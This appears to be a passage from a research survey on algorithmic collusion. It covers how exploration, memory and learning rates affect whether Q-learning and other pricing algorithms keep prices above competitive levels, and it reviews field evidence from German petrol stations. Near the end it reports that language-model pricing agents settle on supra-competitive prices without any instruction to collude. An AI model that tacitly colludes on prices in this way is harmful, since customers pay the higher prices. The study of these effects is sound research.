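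Xu and Zhao measured the delay in a market with identical products, no costs and 100 prices between 0.1 and 1. They set $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-10}$ and started from optimistic estimates. Long stretches pass without any experiment, so they used a formula to calculate what happens in between instead of simulating every period. They counted time in units of $1/\varepsilon$ periods, the average gap between one firm's experiments, so a time of 1,000 means about 1,000 experiments by each firm that explores.

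They describe the results with a random walk. The algorithms start $L$ steps away from the competitive state. In each unit of time they move one step closer with probability $p$, one step further away with probability $q$, or stay put. The expected time to arrive is

$$H=\frac{1}{p-q}\left[L-\frac{q\,(1-r^L)}{p-q}\right],\qquad\text{where } r=q/p.$$

If $p$ is larger than $q$, convergence time grows roughly in proportion to $L$. If $q$ is larger, the term in $r^L$ dominates and convergence time grows exponentially with $L$. This model accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of convergence time.

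The learning rate $\alpha$ and the discount factor $\delta$ determine $L$, $p$ and $q$. The distance $L$ depends on $\alpha(1-\delta)$, the speed at which an algorithm adjusts its estimate of the value of the price it currently prefers. This speed was 3 percent in the example, and a slower adjustment means more steps. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ depend on $\alpha\delta$, the weight that an experiment gives to the value of the best price. When both firms explore at random, a larger weight raises $q$ more than $p$, and on Xu and Zhao's fitted lines $q$ overtakes $p$ at a weight of about 0.023.

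A higher discount factor therefore makes the walk longer and biases it away from competition. For a learning rate of 0.1, the fitted lines give roughly these times.

| Discount factor | Steps to the competitive state | $p$ | $q$ | Experiments per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 2,700 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 8,700 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 0.061 | 0.074 | 77,000 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 19 million |

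At a discount factor of 0.9, the same lines imply more than $10^{17}$ experiments, far too many to simulate. The exploration schedule that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely gives each firm about 250,000 random moves in total. Even 2,700 experiments would take a firm about 31 years if it set one price per hour and explored 1 percent of the time, assuming the count is the same at a rate that high.

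The learning rate has a less regular effect. At a discount factor of 0.75, the fitted lines give these times, partly by extrapolation.

| Learning rate | Experiments per firm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,400 |
| 0.1 | 580,000 |
| 0.05 | 12 million |
| 0.02 | 210,000 |
| 0.01 | 330,000 |

Lowering the learning rate makes the walk longer. At first this increases the time enormously, because $q$ is still larger than $p$ and the time grows exponentially with the length of the walk. Once the rate is below about 0.03, $p$ is larger and the time drops, because it now grows only linearly. Lowering the rate further raises the time again. Xu and Zhao also found this pattern in new simulations. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, however, a lower learning rate always meant a longer wait.

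How soon high prices end also depends on the gain from undercutting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the time to convergence rises sharply as the gain from defecting shrinks. An experiment that earns only slightly more than the current action does little to start a price war, and it affects learning almost as an unprofitable one would. This suggests convergence would be slow in markets such as the standard one, where undercutting often adds only a few percent to profit.

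When firms sell identical products, undercutting a rival can almost double a firm's profit, and prices may become competitive quickly. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard learning algorithms often reach the one-shot equilibrium in such markets. The algorithms it considers include Q-learning and several bandits.

### More, longer or better-aimed exploration

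People who call for more exploration may want firms to experiment more often, keep experimenting for longer, or choose their experiments more carefully, and these results separate the three changes.

As long as $\varepsilon$ is small, high prices end sooner when the algorithms experiment more often, because they need about the same number of experiments and complete them faster. But a higher rate also makes it more likely that both firms experiment at the same time, which is how they leave the competitive state. This fits what Xu and Zhao found in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, where players with enough to gain from defecting cooperated less at a rate of 0.00001 than at 0.1, even though each made about 10,000 experiments at either rate.

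The theorem requires longer exploration than the usual decaying schedules provide. However slowly exploration fades under these schedules, the expected number of experiments is finite, so the algorithms can settle permanently at a high price. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026) reports a run in which exploration faded faster than in the baseline and both firms ended at prices of about 0.35, above the equilibrium benchmark. A single run is weak evidence, though, and the theorem does not guarantee that a moderately slower schedule would have prevented the high prices.

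Better-aimed exploration has the largest effect in the difficult cases. Xu and Zhao varied which prices each firm could try: any price, only prices that would have earned more than its current one, or only the best reply to the rival's price. The table covers 960 combinations of settings for each pair of firms and shows time in units of $1/\varepsilon$ periods.

| How the two firms experiment | Median time | Longest time |
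|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
| One at random, the other never | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| One at random, the other with profitable prices only | 700 | 93,000 |
| Both with profitable prices only | 600 | 120,000 |
| Both with best replies only | 560 | 84,000 |
| One at random, the other with best replies only | 57 | 5,100 |
| One with best replies only, the other never | 60 | 3,800 |

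When both firms explored at random, 7 percent of the combinations had not reached competition after about 10 billion units of time, so the worst cases take longer than 6.1 billion units. Keeping just one firm from trying unprofitable prices cut the longest time to 140,000 units or less. This also explains why competition is more likely when one firm enters after the other has stopped exploring.

The median time improved much less, and sometimes not at all. It was slightly higher when one firm never explored than when both explored at random. Adding well-chosen experiments could also delay the end of high prices. When one firm tried only best replies, the median was 60 if the other firm never explored and 560 if it also tried only best replies.

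To aim experiments this way, a firm has to know its rival's price and enough about demand to tell which prices would be profitable. With that information, it could update synchronously. Xu and Zhao prove that standard Q-learning with synchronous updating always reaches the competitive state in these games, even without exploration. Asker and colleagues had already shown that it could not settle in any other state, but had not ruled out that it might cycle forever. A firm with less information, if its product is identical to its rival's, could experiment only with prices slightly below its current one, which would avoid the deep cuts that inflate estimates most.

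### Algorithms with memory

Xu and Zhao's theorem covers only algorithms that do not remember past prices. In the games Xu and Zhao study, the competitive price is the only equilibrium for such algorithms. When algorithms do remember past prices, high prices backed by punishment can also be an equilibrium, so an algorithm may keep prices high even after it has learned everything there is to learn.

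Economists call the general result the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any combination of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force it down to. In the two-price version of the standard market, this includes every feasible pair of average profits in which both firms earn more than 0.223.

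In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study Q-learning algorithms that remember a fixed number of past periods and whose learning rate falls each time they revisit an entry in their table of estimates. They prove that these algorithms will probably keep an equilibrium's strategies forever if every deviation from that equilibrium is strictly unprofitable, the estimates start close enough to the correct values for it, and the learning rate is small enough.

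This argument shows which outcomes can last once the algorithms are near them, but not that algorithms starting elsewhere will reach them. By the same argument, low prices can also last when always charging them is a strict equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) goes further for algorithms with one period of memory and bounded experimentation, giving sufficient conditions for them to lock in supra-competitive prices and a bound on the probability of meeting those conditions.

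Bertrand and colleagues suggested that removing the self-play assumption from their proof would require working out how much time the algorithms spend on each strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, take this approach to the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory and constant exploration. They prove that, at a low enough learning rate, the players keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Neither cooperation nor defection is therefore permanent, so the important question is how long each lasts.

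Their rule of thumb compares two equilibria, win-stay, lose-shift and always defecting. A player abandons a strategy when the ranking of two estimates flips, which is most likely where the estimates are close together. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore find the smallest gap between estimates in each equilibrium and predict that the one with the larger minimum will dominate. Cooperation should dominate if the discount factor exceeds

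$$\delta^c=\frac{2\,(r_{DC}+r_{DD}-r_{CC}-r_{CD})}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2\,(r_{CC}-r_{DD})-\varepsilon\,(r_{CC}+r_{DC}-r_{DD}-r_{CD})\right]}.$$

In the investment game with $g=1.8$, this threshold is 0.31 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and 0.40 at a rate of 0.2. At a rate of 0.5 it exceeds 1, so no discount factor is high enough. Patient players who never stop exploring should therefore still cooperate most of the time if they explore moderately, but should defect if they explore heavily.

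In the two-price version of the standard market, by contrast, the rule predicts that low prices will dominate however patient the firms are, because the threshold is $(0.031+0.105)/0.114\approx1.19$ with very little exploration and rises with more. At a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest gap is about 0.077 under win-stay, lose-shift and 0.105 when both firms always charge the low price. In the simulations by Den Boer and colleagues, about half the runs in this market ended in a collusive equilibrium when exploration faded slowly. If the rule is right, those firms would have spent most of their time at low prices had they kept experimenting.

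Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million periods for each. The rule scored about 0.91 at predicting whether cooperative strategies dominate, where a perfect rule scores 1 and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting when both players cooperate more than half the time. The tests cover only learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2 and discount factors up to 0.85. Outside that range, the results often still depended on the starting estimates after 200 million periods, so slow convergence is also a problem for algorithms with memory.

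Exploration that never stops can even favour collusion if it is vanishingly rare. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies firms that hold beliefs about their rivals' strategies, respond almost optimally to those beliefs and test them against data. A firm whose beliefs pass the test may still experiment with new ones, but does so less often when it expects higher profits. In the simplest version, the probability of experimenting is $\xi^{V}$, where $V$ is the firm's expected discounted profit and $\xi$ is a small number. If $\xi=0.01$, a firm with $V=1$ experiments after 1 percent of the tests its beliefs pass, and a firm with $V=2$ after 0.01 percent.

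Outcomes with low profits break down sooner because at least one firm keeps experimenting. As $\xi$ shrinks towards zero, the firms spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the expected profit of the least profitable firm. In repeated Cournot competition, Wang and Wu prove that every stochastically stable outcome is more profitable than the one-shot equilibrium if firms are patient, remember enough periods and can observe one another's output accurately. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit they could earn by all producing the same amount.

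Exploration also never stops in Xu and Zhao's model, but there a firm is about equally likely to experiment whether its profits are high or low. The two models lead to opposite conclusions partly because of this difference and partly because of memory, without which high prices could not be an equilibrium. Unlike ordinary Q-learning algorithms, Wang and Wu's firms also need a model of the market and have to learn in coordinated rounds. Neither result settles whether endless exploration would lead to competition among independent Q-learning algorithms with memory and many possible prices.

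## Whether firms would choose exploration rates that keep prices high

In most simulations, the researcher decides how much the algorithms explore and gives both firms the same rule. A real firm would choose its own rate. It might explore more than its rival to discover profitable price cuts first, and if both firms increased their exploration for this reason, high prices might not last.

Conjeaud models this choice as a two-stage game. In the first stage, two firms each pick a constant exploration rate between 0 and 1 for a memoryless epsilon-greedy Q-learning algorithm, without seeing the other's choice. In the second, the algorithms play the same one-shot game forever, starting from random estimates, and each firm collects its long-run average payoff. A pair of rates is an equilibrium if neither firm could earn more by changing its own rate. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium, both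 firms earn more than in the equilibrium of the one-shot game.

The theorem applies to symmetric games whose actions can be ordered from least to most cooperative. A firm must always gain when its rival cooperates more, and the least cooperative action must be the one-shot equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma and first-price auctions meet these conditions, and so does the standard market if the allowed prices run from the one-shot equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

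### Why exact competition is not an equilibrium

Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with $g=1.8$ illustrates the proof. As before, each player gets 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the other player gets 1.8.

Suppose player 1 is greedy and player 2 explores. Both are myopic with a learning rate of 0.1, and player 1 starts with estimates of 3.5 for cooperation and 2.5 for defection. While player 1 cooperates, player 2 learns by experimenting that defection earns more and starts to defect. Player 1's estimates then fall towards 1.8 for cooperation and 2 for defection. After about 60 defections in a row by player 2, player 1's estimate for cooperation is below 2, while its estimate for defection stays above 2 because defection always earns at least that much. Player 1 then defects forever, because it could only raise its estimate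 for cooperation by experimenting, which it never does.

Player 2 also learns that defection is best, but half of its random moves are still cooperative. At an exploration rate of 0.1, it cooperates in 5 percent of periods, so the long-run payoffs are

$$\text{greedy player: }0.95\times2+0.05\times3.8=2.09,$$

$$\text{exploring player: }0.95\times2+0.05\times1.8=1.99.$$

At any rate $\varepsilon$, the greedy player earns $2+0.9\varepsilon$ and the explorer earns $2-0.1\varepsilon$.

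If both players are greedy, the outcome depends on their starting estimates. Suppose each starts with the average payoff against a rival that chooses at random, which is 2.7 for cooperation and 2.9 for defection. Both defect at first and earn 2. After three periods, their estimates for defection have dropped to 2.66, so both switch to cooperation, earn 3.6 and never switch back. With other starting estimates they defect forever, but Conjeaud proves that neither can average less than 2 in the long run. Since some starting estimates lead to lasting cooperation, the expected payoff is above 2.

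The theorem follows from these payoffs. Two greedy algorithms are an equilibrium, because a player that started to explore would earn less than 2. If only one player explores, it earns less than 2 and would do better to stop. If both explore and one of them earns 2 or less, that player could earn more than 2 by becoming greedy. In any other equilibrium, therefore, both players explore and both earn more than 2.

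The theorem rules out exactly competitive payoffs, but it allows payoffs that are only slightly higher. Against a rival that explores at a rate of 0.1, a player that becomes greedy is guaranteed only 2.09, a profit gain of 0.06. Two players who always preferred defection and explored at that rate would each earn 2.08, which is above the competitive payoff only because they sometimes cooperate by accident.

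### Why firms explore more than is good for them jointly

To find out how profitable the equilibria are, Conjeaud simulated the standard market with 15 prices between the one-shot price and the monopoly price. Each firm could choose from 40 exploration rates, which gives 1,600 pairs. For each pair, the algorithms played 50 runs of 2 million periods, and the firms' payoffs were their average profits over the last 1,000 periods.

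Two equilibria appeared, one in which both firms are greedy and one in which both explore at the same positive rate. That rate is higher than the one that would maximise their joint profit. From most pairs of rates, the firms' best replies lead towards the second equilibrium.

Profits were highest at moderate exploration rates. Part of these profits comes from exploration alone, because none of the 15 prices is below the one-shot price. Two firms that always priced at random would have a profit gain of about 0.56. The best pair of rates must yield at least that much, and it involves less exploration than the equilibrium, so random pricing cannot explain all of the profit.

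The investment game helps explain why firms explore too much. When both players prefer cooperation, a random defection raises the defector's payoff by 0.2 and lowers the other player's by 1.8. If their preferences do not change, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Exploration rates | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 7.04 |
| Player 1 at 0.3, player 2 at 0.1 | 3.54 | 3.34 | 6.88 |
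| Both 0.3 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 6.72 |

Each player gains a little by exploring more, but both lose if both do it.

In simulations with $g=1.7$, Conjeaud found that the player with the higher exploration rate learned sooner that defection pays more. It then defected for a while as the other kept cooperating, and these phases became longer and more frequent as its rate increased. The other player could limit its losses by exploring more too, but this shortened the phases in which both cooperated. Large differences between the two rates also made the players less likely to reach the pattern of repeated cooperation at all.

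A player has reason to limit its exploration, because cooperation disappears if it explores too much. With $g=1.8$, the average equilibrium exploration rate was 0.079, far below Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold of 0.67 for equal rates. Competition over exploration rates therefore reduces cooperation between two players but does not eliminate it.

Letting players choose their own exploration rates reduces payoffs more when there are more players. Conjeaud extended the game so that each player earns its average payoff against all the others. Payoffs fell as players were added even when every player explored at a rate of 0.079, but they fell much further when each player chose its own rate. One player's exploration has less effect on overall cooperation in a larger group, so each player has less reason to limit its own exploration.

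### What firms would have to foresee

The theorem assumes that firms know the long-run payoff from every pair of exploration rates and care about nothing else. If the algorithms set one price per hour, 2 million periods last about 228 years. A firm that discounts future profit would also count what it earns while the algorithms are still learning, so its best rate could be different.

Even runs this long may be too short to show the long-run payoffs in the theorem. Xu and Zhao's result implies that long-run payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma approach the competitive level as both exploration rates shrink towards zero. At exactly zero, they are higher because two greedy algorithms can cooperate forever. Long-run payoffs therefore drop as soon as both players explore even slightly, but a simulation can end before the drop appears. The simulated payoffs may matter more to a firm, but the theorem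 does not cover them.

A firm might instead find a good rate by testing different versions of its algorithm and keeping the most profitable one. A short test could be misleading, because the gain from exploiting a cooperative rival comes before the loss of cooperation. Firms that relied on short tests would probably explore even more than in Conjeaud's equilibrium.

Firms also have to stick to their choice. Suppose two greedy algorithms have settled on cooperation, as in the example above, and one owner overrides its algorithm and defects. That owner earns an extra 0.2 per period for eight periods, until the other algorithm's estimate for cooperation drops below 2.66 and it defects too. The first period of joint defection costs the owner 1.6, which cancels the whole gain. This discourages such overrides even though the other algorithm has no memory of past actions, because its estimates fall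 when it is exploited.

Changing the exploration rate during the game would be more tempting. A random defection earns a player an extra 0.2 while both cooperate, but a random act of cooperation loses it 0.2 while both defect. A player free to adjust its rate would therefore want to explore while both cooperate and stop while both defect. Conjeaud's model does not allow this, so it does not show whether cooperation would survive.

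The theorem's conclusion also changes if firms can choose their starting estimates. A firm can then start a greedy algorithm with estimates so low that the first action it tries always looks best, so the algorithm repeats that action forever. If both firms fix the competitive price this way, neither can gain by changing its algorithm, so competition is an equilibrium. Conjeaud regards this case as pathological because the algorithms learn nothing. But real firms can set a fixed price, so the theorem does not show that competition is impossible when firms choose their own software.

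### Choosing a bias towards cooperation

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, keeps the exploration rate fixed and lets each player choose how much to favour cooperation. A player with bias $b$ cooperates whenever

$$Q_C+b>Q_D,$$

where $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ are its estimates for cooperation and defection. In the main example, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2.5 and the other player −0.5. Compte scales the estimates to match payoffs per period, so a bias of 0.04 is 4 percent of what joint defection earns.

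A bias can help because players usually have to experiment at the same time to leave joint defection. At a learning rate of 0.5, players without a bias had a 4 percent chance of leaving it within 10,000 periods when their exploration rate was 0.025, and a 92 percent chance when it was 0.1. But more exploration also made cooperation shorter. Average payoffs peaked at 1.18 with an exploration rate of 0.075 and fell to 1.07 at 0.2.

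Compte then fixed the rate at 0.1 and varied the biases, simulating each pair of biases in 90 runs of 10,000 periods. Each run started from estimates that slightly favoured defection.

| Player 1's bias | Player 2's bias | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
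| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

A small bias raises a player's payoff even if the other player has none, because it makes long spells of joint defection less common. A large bias lets the other player defect with little consequence. In equilibrium, both players choose a bias of 0.04 or both choose 0.06. The second equilibrium is fragile, since a player who switched to 0.04 would earn 1.80 instead of 1.81. It disappeared in runs ten times as long, though those runs still had equilibria with positive biases, at 0.02 and 0.04.

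Choosing no bias can also be an equilibrium, for two different reasons. At a learning rate of 0.1, unbiased players never escaped from defection in 100,000 periods, and giving one player a small bias did not help. In another game, where a player loses less by cooperating while the other defects, unbiased players cooperated most of the time in long runs, so neither gained by adding a bias.

Compte also tested a logit duopoly with seven prices from 1.40, the competitive price, to 2.00. Without a bias, both firms charged 1.40 about 60 percent of the time, and the profit gain was about 0.18. When both firms chose a bias towards prices that would be profitable if the rival matched them, the equilibrium profit gain was about 0.67. These figures come from only eight runs for each pair of biases, so the exact equilibrium is uncertain, but the difference in profits is large.

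In both models, firms do better than under competition but do not reach the most profitable joint choice. In Compte's prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players would earn 1.87 with biases of 0.08, more than in either equilibrium, but each would then prefer a smaller bias. The effects they report differ in direction because the baselines differ. Conjeaud finds that choosing exploration rates reduces cooperation compared with the rates that would be best for both firms, while Compte finds that choosing biases increases it compared with having no bias.

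### When different algorithms meet

In both models, firms cannot switch away from Q-learning, and Conjeaud calls play against other algorithms an important open question. Den Boer and colleagues had already found that a firm facing a Q-learning rival could earn more by switching to Exp3.

In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) pitted already trained Q-learning algorithms against two neural-network methods, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-networks, the latter of which replace Q-learning's table of estimates with a network. Both newer methods quickly earned more than their Q-learning rivals. Prices tended to be lower when the two newer methods faced each other. Among Q-learning algorithms, the one with the higher learning rate consistently earned more, much as the player with the higher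 exploration rate exploited the other in Conjeaud's simulations.

Newer methods may not always lead to lower prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also reports that proximal policy optimisation moves towards the one-shot equilibrium, with both identical and differentiated products. But the same method produced high prices in Frick's simulations of the standard market.

Large language models can also set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a Q-learning algorithm, which kept learning in ten runs and did not in the other ten. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning algorithm did not respond, and prices repeatedly drifted down towards the competitive level. Each run lasted at most 1,000 rounds, which is very short for Q-learning, so the runs are weak evidence of where prices would eventually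 settle.

Some pairs of different algorithms keep prices high. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* attributes one such case to the two algorithms being similar, and concludes that firms don't need exactly the same program or settings to keep prices high.

Firms might also choose how much their algorithms remember. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda varied how much one firm's Q-learning algorithm remembered, while the other firm's always remembered one period. The firms competed in Klein's market, where they take turns setting prices, cost is zero and the monopoly price is 0.50. The average prices and profits below combine the groups of runs that Siegieda reports.

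| Second firm's memory | Runs at the monopoly price | Average price | Second firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| One period | 25% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Two periods | 51% | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Unequal memory made constant prices more common in Siegieda's simulations, and Siegieda concludes that it stabilises collusion. But when one algorithm had memory and its rival had none, 74 percent of runs settled at the lowest price above cost. A firm facing a rival with one period of memory would earn more by giving its own algorithm some memory too, which would also raise prices.

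*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the choice a firm might actually face. Its firms choose among already trained algorithms and decide how each one will continue to learn. They consider profit over a limited number of rounds rather than the long run. The researchers ran the algorithms against one another, built a table of the resulting profits and looked for equilibria in the firms' choices.

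When costs were equal, high prices could be an equilibrium for Q-learning, for UCB and for language models. Luo and colleagues found less collusion among Q-learning algorithms when there were fewer rounds or when the starting estimates were pessimistic. UCB algorithms colluded more overall than Q-learning algorithms. But a Q-learning algorithm with random starting estimates was a best reply to most UCB algorithms, so a firm might not want to keep using UCB.

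Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived when firms with different costs used the same algorithm and settings. When Luo and colleagues let the firms choose, unequal costs reduced collusion substantially.

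## Whether the simulations tell us about real sellers

The simulations can describe a market only if its sellers use software that learns from its own price experiments, and many do not. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* cites a 2024 study by Calzolari and Hanspach of the repricing tools that outside firms offer to sellers on platforms such as Amazon. The study found that 56 percent of providers claim to use some form of AI, while 44 percent use simpler methods such as fixed rules. Only 27 percent of the tools learn by themselves, according to their providers. But researchers at Alibaba have described a pricing algorithm that uses a form of Q-learning, and China's leading budget hotel group uses reinforcement learning to set discounts.

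Sellers using such software would also have to wait for it to learn and bear any profits lost while it experimented. Its strategy would then have to work against rivals it had not trained against.

### How long learning takes

German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour on average, according to Frick. At that rate, a million periods would take about 114 years.

| Result in simulations | Periods | Time at one price per hour |
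|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation reaches high prices | 5,000 | 7 months |
| Trained Q-learning algorithms return to high prices with a new rival | 40,000 | 4.6 years |
| Some soft actor-critic algorithms learn to punish price cuts | 50,000 | 5.7 years |
| Untrained Q-learning algorithms settle in the standard market | 1.5 million | 171 years |

A seller that changed its price every minute could fit a million periods into two years. But a period has to be long enough for customers to respond, and a shop that makes a few sales an hour would learn almost nothing from one minute's profit. A chain could pool data from many shops, though those shops would face different rivals.

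The discount factor creates a related problem. If a period lasts an hour, a discount factor of 0.95 means that profit a week away counts for about 0.02 percent of profit now. A firm that values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's has an hourly discount factor of about 0.999994. A discount factor that high makes punishment a stronger deterrent but slows learning. By Calvano and colleagues' loose measure, $\alpha(1-\delta)$, new information would have less than 1/8,000 of the weight it had in the original simulations. Frick avoids the problem by having the algorithms maximise average profit, which requires no discount factor.

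### Who pays for the experiments

In the main case that Calvano and colleagues examined, each firm makes about 250,000 random moves, equivalent to 28 years of setting one price per hour. How much these moves cost the firm depends on which prices it can choose from. In the standard market, nearly all of the available prices are above the one-shot price, so two firms that price at random each earn about 0.280, compared with 0.223 under competition. Customers bear the cost of these experiments by paying higher prices. A firm would still prefer that only its rival experiment, because it earns 0.314 by charging 1.58 against a rival that prices at random.

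Random pricing costs a firm much more when some of the prices it can choose are below cost. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) gave firms 20 prices between about 1.36 and 2.74 and varied the cost per unit. They raised product quality along with cost, so competitive profit stayed the same. The table shows a firm's profit relative to competitive profit.

| Cost per unit | Both firms price at random | Only the rival prices at random, and the firm responds optimally |
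|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +13% | +80% |
| 1.3 | −8% | +39% |
| 1.5 | −36% | +11% |
| 1.7 | −73% | −15% |

At a cost of 1.7, a firm earns less than it would under competition even if it does not experiment, because its rival often sells below cost. Few firms would accept such low profits for years in the hope of higher prices later. The algorithms still reached profit gains of about 0.7 here, so high prices do not depend on experiments being cheap.

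### Whether algorithms trained offline still collude

A firm can avoid these costs by training its algorithm in a simulated market before using it in the real one. But the firm would have to simulate its rivals too, and it does not know their algorithms. Eschenbaum and colleagues tested whether strategies learned with one rival carry over to another.

They trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms with Calvano and colleagues' learning rate and exploration schedule. The profit gain during training was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. They then switched off learning and exploration and matched each algorithm with one from another training run. When the two runs differed only in their random numbers, average profit fell to about the competitive level and did not recover when play continued. When the new rival also had a different cost, the average profit gain was 72 percent lower than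 in training.

The algorithms had adapted too closely to their training partners. Two pairs could settle at the same high price and still respond differently to a price cut. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one algorithm from each of two such pairs, prices could end up at several levels, none of them the price both pairs had originally charged.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with 15 prices. They measured prices rather than profits, as a share of the distance from the one-shot level to the monopoly level. This share fell from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a new one. Luo and colleagues found that two separately trained Q-learning algorithms can earn less than competitive profit if neither adapts.

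Collusion returns if the algorithms keep learning. In tests by Eschenbaum and colleagues, the algorithms regained high profits without any further exploration, but again slowly. Luo and colleagues report that recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds in earlier rematching studies. Offline training therefore removes most of the delay and the cost of random pricing, but firms might still face several years of lower profits.

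Eschenbaum and colleagues also limited each algorithm's input to its own last price, which forced it to learn a simpler strategy. At higher cost levels, the algorithms then reached high prices in training and kept them when matched with new rivals. Because such algorithms cannot punish a price cut, this is spurious collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should watch for rivals that coordinate how they design their algorithms, for example through a shared industry understanding of how to set them up.

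Trained algorithms may also compete with human sellers. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* describes an experiment in which people competed against Q-learning algorithms that had finished learning. The algorithms raised prices mainly when they competed with one another. With two firms, prices were similar whether a person faced an algorithm or another person, but were higher when two algorithms competed. With three firms, replacing one person with an algorithm made the market more competitive.

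### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

No public record shows which stations did so, so the researchers inferred it from changes in pricing behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same main title. For each station, they found the week in which each of four measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least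 two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. The idea is that a brand's headquarters can subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher if all had adopted than if none had.

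An earlier version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used three measures instead of four and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 percent, when both adopted, and did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

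These results are good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without local competitors should have gained too. The delay and the response to price cuts are consistent with algorithms that learn to punish undercutting.

But the researchers never observed the algorithms, so the data cannot identify the mechanism, let alone an exploration rate. Under most accounts in this debate, prices rise more when every firm uses similar software. For example, UCB sellers often kept prices high against each other but not against other algorithms, and prices can drift upwards together when firms estimate demand while ignoring rivals. A programmed rule to match price cuts would also produce the observed response. Assad and colleagues discuss a model by Brown and MacKay in which pricing algorithms raise prices without any collusion.

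The timing does not fit ordinary Q-learning either. A year contains only 8,760 hourly prices, too few even for Frick's soft actor-critic algorithms to learn to punish reliably. The stations' software may have started with historical data, as Clark and Ershov say such products do. They think many of these algorithms also use reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, by contrast, says the neural networks reported in petrol pricing rely on existing data sets instead of learning through interaction. If the German software works this way, it may not have explored at all.

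Many stations may also have bought the same pricing software. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. A common supplier could raise prices through shared data or a shared pricing rule, even if no algorithm learned to collude. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of stations' pricing software to show whether competitors bought the same product.

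### Language models as sellers

Large language models can set prices without a training phase in the market. A prompt describes the firm's goal and recent results, and the model outputs a price. The model has no exploration rate. Its general knowledge includes the ideas that price wars are costly and that high margins can be profitable, so it can set high prices without first finding them by random trial.

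*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete in the standard market for 300 periods, or less than two weeks at one price per hour. After this short run, prices were above the one-shot level, even though the prompts did not mention collusion.

The wording of the prompt served partly as an exploration setting. Fish and colleagues told the agents in one version to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. In another, they encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales, which led to lower prices. They also inserted worries about price wars into the agents' notes and reran the market from that point. Prices rose, which suggests that expected retaliation helps keep them high. Garra repeated the prompt comparison with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and 76 percent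 of runs ended above the one-shot price with the profitability prompt, compared with 29 percent with the exploration prompt.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) measured how such agents change their prices, using inexpensive models from four providers at their lowest reasoning setting. Four firms competed in a version of the standard market with a one-shot price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 periods per run. The price changes in the table for each model cover every market that model took part in.

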